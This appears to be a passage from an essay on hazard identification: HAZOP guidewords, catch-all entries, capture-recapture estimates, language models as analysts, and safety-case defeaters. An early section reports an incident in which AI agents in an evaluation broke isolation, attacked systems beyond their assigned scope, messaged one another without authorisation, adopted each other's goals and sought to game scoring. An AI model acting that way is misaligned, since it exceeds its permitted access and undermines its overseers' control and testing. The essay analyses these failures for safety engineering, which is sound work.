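Even a correct entry might have led to the wrong safeguard, because the guideword can't show whether an agent will misread a limit or ignore it. A team that wrote "the agent exceeds its scope" could have assumed that the agent would misunderstand the scope, and recommended clearer instructions. But METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Instructions may still matter, since OpenAI later found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation could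 fall more than a hundredfold with the system prompt and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses.

### Every guideword fits afterwards

Anyone who has read the reports can fit the incident to all seven basic guidewords, so finding a guideword that fits does not show that the standard list "covered" the incident.

| Guideword | Description of the incident |
|---|---|
| No | The agents had no safe way to give up on an impossible task |
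| More | Agents that used more reasoning effort could be more likely to join the message board |
| Less | The agents were less isolated than OpenAI intended |
| As well as | The agents exchanged messages as well as working on their own tasks |
| Part of | Only part of the isolation held, because indirect routes to the internet stayed open |
| Reverse | An evaluation intended to make models safer led to an attack |
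| Other than | The agents attacked systems other than their assigned targets |

The timing words work too. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, which is "late".

Fitting all seven guidewords to the incident doesn't amount to predicting it, because they would have fitted incidents that never happened just as well, such as the agents all refusing to start or sabotaging one another's work. The entry for "reverse" is hardly more than a play on words, and nobody could have designed a safeguard from it.

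The published accounts don't agree on what the agents were trying to do. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online as a primary driver. "Other than the intended method" fits both explanations, although they suggest different remedies. Hiding the solutions would do little to stop agents that are trying to find out how they are scored.

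OpenAI's names for what went wrong are more informative than the guidewords. OpenAI identifies four patterns: reward hacking (gaining a reward in an unintended way), persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Each fits a cell. For instance, persistence is "more" applied to effort, and an adopted goal is "other than" the assigned one. The patterns are good candidates for named guidewords in the next study of this kind. But OpenAI found them by studying transcripts of what the agents had done, so they don't show what the standard list would have produced in June.

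Claims for other methods need the same caution. Mylius cites a pilot of STPA at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in a service. According to Google, finding them at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is better evidence than fitting words to an event, because the engineers identified actual defects that someone could have fixed, but it is still a judgement about what an earlier analysis would have achieved.

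### What AI developers rely on instead

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) build a safety case for robots with machine-learning components. They use an extended HAZOP and fault trees to work out a robot's safety requirements, then look for evidence that its components meet them. In a safety case like this, if the guidewords don't lead analysts to a hazard, it may never become a requirement, and testing against the requirements won't reveal the omission.

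Mylius examined the safety frameworks that four frontier model developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, had in place by 2025. He found that they mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting but described no systematic method of identifying hazards. None of the claims in those frameworks therefore depended on how well a guideword list covers the possible hazards.

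They rested mainly on "if-then" commitments, under which a company promises to take certain precautions if its models reach certain capabilities. Here the list that may be incomplete is the list of dangerous capabilities, rather than the list of deviations. If a company tests for skill in cyberattacks and biology but the danger comes from something else, none of its thresholds will apply.

Mylius argues that without a systematic method, a developer can't be highly confident that its safety case covers every significant risk. This seems right for arguments that work through a list of hazards, but less clearly right for an argument that a model is unable to do serious harm, because such a model would be safe even if it misbehaved in ways nobody had listed. That argument gets harder to make as models improve, though, and the July incident shows that some models can already attack well-defended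 systems. Mylius also accepts that a company worried about a few specific hazards should concentrate on preventing those instead of trying to cover everything.

The four pillars of OpenAI's plan after the incident are security and containment, monitoring, alignment (training models to act as intended) and incident response. Hazard identification is not one of them, although analysing hazards could be part of any of them. Containment can stop behaviour that nobody has named, just as testing a tanker's contents stops unknown chemicals. Monitoring depends more on knowing what to look for. OpenAI says it used what it learned from investigating the incident to make its monitors better at detecting the types of behaviour involved.

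## What would make a catch-all count as evidence?

An entry under "other than" is useful evidence only if an outside assessor could check it and find it inadequate. "No hazard identified" fails this test because it looks the same after a thorough search as after a short one. A team can give the assessor more to check by setting narrower questions beforehand, recording how it searched, comparing its findings with real incidents, or having a second team repeat the work. Comparing the two teams' findings also gives an estimate of how many hazards both missed, although the estimate tends to be too low.

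### Sub-prompts fixed in advance

A team can split "other than" into narrower questions before the study starts, which is also when IEC says any added guidewords should be settled. For a fuel transfer, most of these questions can come from the published guides, whose conflicting examples cover a different material, source, destination or activity. The team could add a different operating state and a different method. It should also decide where the answers will come from, such as the depot's stock list, so that the assessor can check the worksheet against the same source.

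*Managing Epistemic Uncertainties in the Underlying Models of Safety Assessment* (Leong, 2018) offers six broader headings for finding doubts about a safety analysis: human, organisation, technology, process, information and environment. A HAZOP team could use them as prompts for "other than". Leong evaluated the approach through worked applications, peer review and interviews with practitioners. This is better evidence that people can use the headings than that the headings help them find more hazards.

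The sub-prompts can be incomplete, just as the guidewords can, so the team still needs to ask "anything else?" at the end. Answering every sub-prompt also shows little about how good the answers are. In the STPA tool described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, software creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and a language model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. The paper calls this "completeness by construction", but on the same three systems one model averaged 45 unsafe control actions per system and another averaged 183. Some of the difference may come from how many controllers and control actions each model proposed, since the software makes the slots from the model's own list.

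Eight of another model's answers were cut off partway, and the software recorded those slots as "not applicable". The log preserves what happened, but an assessor who only counted completed slots would assume the model had considered those eight and answered "not applicable".

### What to write instead of "no hazard identified"

A better record lists what the team considered, where it looked and why it stopped. Here is an invented entry for the refuelling example.

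| Field | Entry for "other than the intended fuel" |
|---|---|
| Considered | Petrol, heavy fuel oil, lubricating oil, seawater |
| Sources | The supply vessel's tank plan; two years of delivery notes |
| People | Pump operator, ship's engineer, fuel supplier; nobody with knowledge of additives |
| Why the search stopped | The team finished both documents, then had no new ideas for ten minutes |
| Left out | Deliberate tampering, which a security review covers |

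An assessor can compare the first two rows with the ship's own papers, and the third row shows a gap that someone could fill. The entry also gives two reasons for stopping. Reaching the end of the tank plan is much the stronger reason, because it means the team has considered every tank on it, while ten minutes without an idea may only mean the team was tired.

Software engineers have the same difficulty when they inspect code and design documents for defects. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, cite a review in which inspections found 57 per cent of defects on average, but conclude that few organisations have a set procedure for deciding when to stop inspecting. Those that do often compare the number of defects found with past results. An unusually high number suggests a poor document, and an unusually low number suggests a poor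 inspection. This works only if inspections vary more than documents do. Otherwise, organisations reinspect good documents and pass bad ones.

A fuller record is evidence of effort, but a team can search carefully in the wrong place. Writing up 200 "other than" cells at five minutes each would also take almost 17 hours, so most teams would have to keep fuller records only for cells where a mistake could do serious harm.

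### Replaying past incidents

An incident replay compares a team's worksheet with incidents that actually happened. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, did this for two hospital teams that had each used FMEA to study how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. The hospitals' incident database contained 22 relevant reports from the previous three years. The teams had anticipated the type of failure in 13 of them, or 59 per cent. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports a similar result for lung radiotherapy, where a local FMEA did not include 13 of 38 incidents.

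FMEA doesn't use guidewords, but the missed failures are easy to place in a HAZOP. An omitted dose is "no" applied to giving the drug, and the wrong route is "other than" applied to the route. Most of the shortfall was therefore in a category on the standard list. A HAZOP team might well have found the omitted doses, but that's easy to say in hindsight, just as every guideword seems to fit OpenAI's July incident.

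To avoid this hindsight, the assessor should use worksheets written before the incident, or give a new team the original design without telling them what happened. The assessor also needs a strict rule for what counts as a match, such as counting an entry only if it would have led to a safeguard against the incident. "Other than the intended route" wouldn't qualify, but "nurse injects a drug meant for a slow drip" might.

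Even a fair replay tests only the kinds of failure that people notice and report. The reports that Shebl and colleagues matched to the teams' findings all involved no harm or minor harm. A good score on these is weak evidence about rare disasters, and a new kind of system has no incidents to replay.

### Surprises in operation

Operators can keep testing the list once a system is running. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a reporting system linked to a clinic's FMEA, so that staff who reported a problem saw the failure modes already recorded. In just over 15 months, analysts used the reports to find 16 failure modes that were missing from the original FMEA.

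A company using HAZOP could sort each surprise by whether it fell under a named guideword, fell under "other than", or involved a characteristic that nobody had listed. If 12 of 20 surprises fell under "other than", and five of those were deliveries to the wrong tank, the company would have a good reason to make "wrong destination" a guideword.

Staff may record some surprises under the nearest failure mode on the form rather than describe a new one. A lack of surprises is also weaker evidence than it looks. If surprises occur independently and at a constant rate, 1,000 transfers without one are consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a rate as high as about three in 1,000. Siddique (2026) adds in *The Competence Shadow* that new failure modes often appear years after the design is final, and that companies rarely share their incident databases with outsiders because of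 liability and commercial secrecy.

### Estimating what two teams missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If most of the second catch is marked, the first catch must have included most of the fish. El-Emam and Laitenberger apply this method, called capture-recapture, to defects that two software inspectors find separately. The basic formula is

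N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each inspector, m is the number found by both, and N is the estimated total.

Suppose two HAZOP teams study the same plant. Team A finds 30 hazards and Team B finds 24, with 18 in common, so together they have found 36. Team B found 18 of Team A's 30, or 60 per cent. If Team B is equally good at finding the hazards that Team A missed, its 24 hazards are 60 per cent of the total. The total is then 40, which leaves four that neither team found. Chapman's correction for small samples gives 39.8, with a rough 95 per cent range from the 36 already found up to 45.

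Capture-recapture therefore estimates what share of the hazards the team found, a figure that an auditor of an ordinary HAZOP lacks. But the catch-all needs its own calculation. The table shows one way the same 36 hazards could divide.

| | Team A | Team B | Both | Found in total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named guidewords | 24 | 20 | 17 | 27 | 28 |
| "Other than" | 6 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 24 |
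| All hazards together | 30 | 24 | 18 | 36 | 40 |

The two separate estimates add up to 52 instead of 40, and almost all of the missing hazards are under "other than". The estimate of 24 for "other than" is very imprecise because it rests on a single match, and Chapman's correction reduces it to 16.5. Still, the pooled figure would have been falsely reassuring, because the teams' agreement about the easier hazards hid how little they agreed about the rest.

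The result also depends on what counts as the same hazard. If the assessor decides that three of the 18 matches are different hazards, the estimate rises to 48, with nine still to find. If three more pairs turn out to match, it falls to about 34, with one still to find. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* reports that an early version of the tool compared items by their identifiers, and so found complete disagreement between models that had given the same controllers different names. The later version compared words, but match rates were 43 to 61 percentage points higher in a check that compared meanings.

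### Hazards that neither team can see

The calculation assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find and that the teams' successes are independent. Suppose the plant has another 20 hazards involving a reaction that no one on either team has heard of. The teams still find 30 and 24, with 18 in common, so the estimate is still 40. The true total is 60, so 24 hazards remain unfound instead of four.

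The estimate can be badly wrong even without a complete blind spot, because teams that work independently can still find the same hazards easy. If there are 20 easy hazards and 20 hard ones, each team might have a 90 per cent chance of finding each easy hazard and a 10 per cent chance of finding each hard one. On average, each team would find 20 hazards and about 16 of them would be the same, so the formula would give a total of about 24. Together the teams would already have found nearly that many, and would conclude that they had almost finished when about 16 hazards remained.

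The hospital study shows that shared blind spots occur in practice. Both teams missed omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, so comparing their lists would not have revealed the gap.

El-Emam and Laitenberger tested several versions of the method in a simulation of code inspections by two people. Chapman's version was the best guide to whether a document needed another inspection, and it did better than the usual practice of never reinspecting. Using data from real inspections, however, *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that underestimation was substantial. Two HAZOP teams would provide only two lists to compare, even though each team contains several people.

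The estimate of missing hazards can also be too high. A team of chemists and a team of operators may find few of the same hazards even when together they have found nearly all of them. In most studies, though, an assessor should give a low estimate much less weight than a high one.

### Language models as extra analysts

A language model costs much less than a second HAZOP team. In an early trial, Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, asked ChatGPT 78 questions about three versions of a water heater, using STPA phrases such as "too early" and "not provided". They judged that 64 per cent of the answers contained something correct and useful and 59 per cent contained something incorrect. The share of incorrect words rose from 11 per cent for the simplest heater to 36 per cent for the most complex.

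Diemert and Weber had no independent list of hazards, so they couldn't measure recall, the share of real hazards that ChatGPT finds. They also told ChatGPT that there were no dangerous events besides those they had listed. When they left that instruction out, it suggested others, such as the water freezing. The trial therefore excluded the open-ended suggestions that an "other than" cell is meant to collect.

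Later experiments had the models do more of the work. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, found that ChatGPT might be too unreliable to carry out STPA without human intervention. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, compared ChatGPT with Gemini and found weaknesses in both when used alone.

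Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, had four models write complete HAZOP worksheets from the same plant diagram. All four scored above 86 per cent for similarity to an expert's worksheet on F1, which combines recall with the share of the output that matches, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. A worksheet can evidently resemble an expert's closely even when most of its scenarios are invalid, so the similarity score is poor evidence of recall. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. At 19 to 37 per cent, six to 13 of them would be valid, and an engineer would have to find and reject the rest.

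Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) report the most useful experiment for a catch-all in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*. Their system plans radiotherapy automatically. In two earlier studies, people had identified 68 and 290 possible failures. Staff then used four language models to look for more, and the models proposed 190.

| Outcome | Proposed failures | Share |
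|---|---|---|
| Not meaningful or not relevant | 44 | 23% |
| Duplicates | 67 | 35% |
| New and usable | 79 | 42% |

Most of the new failures were minor, but the experts rated three above the study's threshold for high risk. In the highest-rated one, users skip a quality check because they assume the software or a colleague has done it. An earlier study had listed a similar failure with a different cause, so whether this one counts as new depends on the rule for matching failures.

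Nair and colleagues removed failures that the earlier studies had already found, so their figures don't measure how much of the human list the models would have recovered. They also had no comparison group of experts who spent the same extra time searching without a model. Still, the experiment shows that an extensive human search had missed plausible failures. Newer models may produce fewer useless suggestions than those in either 2026 study, but that wouldn't show that they can replace an independent team.

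### Do several runs count as several teams?

Running one model twice doesn't give two independent teams. In the extreme case, both runs produce the same 24 hazards, and the formula gives 24 × 24 / 24 = 24, which suggests that nothing is left to find. If the runs vary, the estimate is higher, but both runs still depend on what the same model learned in training. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) describes this problem for numerical estimates, where repeated answers from a model share an error specific to the question. For hazards, capture-recapture on many runs estimates how many the model would list if someone kept asking, which may be far fewer than the plant has.

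Models from different companies tend to make similar errors, which limits the benefit of using them as separate teams. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical correlation among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. A more accurate model could therefore find more hazards but be a worse choice for the second team when the first team is also an accurate model.

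Unlike these tasks, an open-ended search for hazards has no right answers. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* offers a closer comparison, since it had models and experts list the limitations of published research. The models' lists overlapped with one another much more than the experts' did. The experts tended to notice different things, as a team using a catch-all needs to do.

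Several models may still be worth using if the team pools their suggestions instead of taking a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions and the best single model on 91 per cent, but at least one model was right on 98 per cent. For a legal question, someone has to work out which answer to trust, but in a hazard study one model's suggestion is enough if the engineers can recognise that it is credible. A vote would discard any hazard that only one model had suggested.

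Siddique argues that engineers should do their own analysis before they see the model's. Those who start from a model's draft may adopt its view of what counts as a hazard and spend their time checking its entries. He assumes that checking would take 60 to 70 per cent of their effort, but has not measured this. Separate work also matters for capture-recapture, because a team that has read the model's list will agree with it more often, and the estimated total will be too low. A human team and a model working separately are probably a better pair than two models, although the team and the model may have learned from the same textbook examples.

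### A candid claim in a safety case

A safety case could report all this without pretending that the catch-all is empty. For the refuelling line, using invented figures, it might make this claim:

> The team listed nine characteristics of the transfer and applied the other ten guidewords to each, examining every meaningful deviation. For "other than", it answered six sub-prompts fixed in advance, using the documents cited in the worksheet. A second team repeated this search separately. The two teams found nine "other than" deviations in total, but only one was found by both, so they probably missed others.

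An assessor can check each sentence. The next step is to list the reasons the claim might be wrong or inadequate, which safety engineers call defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes a rebutting defeater, a reason to think a claim is false, from an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a framework for safety cases, includes a systematic search for defeaters. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), one purpose of this search is to reduce confirmation bias.

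| Defeater | Kind | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A past spill had a cause that isn't in the worksheet | Rebutting | Add the cause and search for similar ones | Resolved |
| The nine characteristics may omit a property of the fuel | Undercutting | Compare them with the supplier's specification | Resolved |
| Both teams trained at the same company and may share a blind spot | Undercutting | Bring in an engineer from another fleet | Accepted as a residual doubt |
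| The second team may have seen the first team's notes | Undercutting | Check who had access | Open |

Eliminative argumentation, a related approach, measures confidence by how many reasons for doubt, or defeaters, the team has removed. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains the notation x|y, which means that a team has resolved x of y defeaters. The table would score 2|4. The notation doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, and a team that honestly adds a fifth doubt can look weaker because its score drops to 2|5. The list of defeaters also has its own catch-all, the doubts nobody thought of, which y doesn't count.

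Assurance 2.0 is stricter about open doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it affects unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the claim that the system is safe. The team must either refute the defeater or accept it as a residual doubt. It could settle the question about the notes by checking access records. But nobody can prove that two teams have no shared blind spot, so someone has to accept that doubt and explain why the system is safe enough anyway. A switch that stops the pump when the receiving tank is nearly full would be a good reason to accept the doubt about overflows, but not about the wrong fuel.

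"Accepted as a residual doubt" could become as empty as "no hazard identified" if teams use it for anything they find inconvenient. Teams can guard against this by stating in advance what would reopen the question. If a refuelling crew later reports a deviation missing from the worksheet, the report becomes a new defeater, and the coverage claim is unsupported again until someone has dealt with it.
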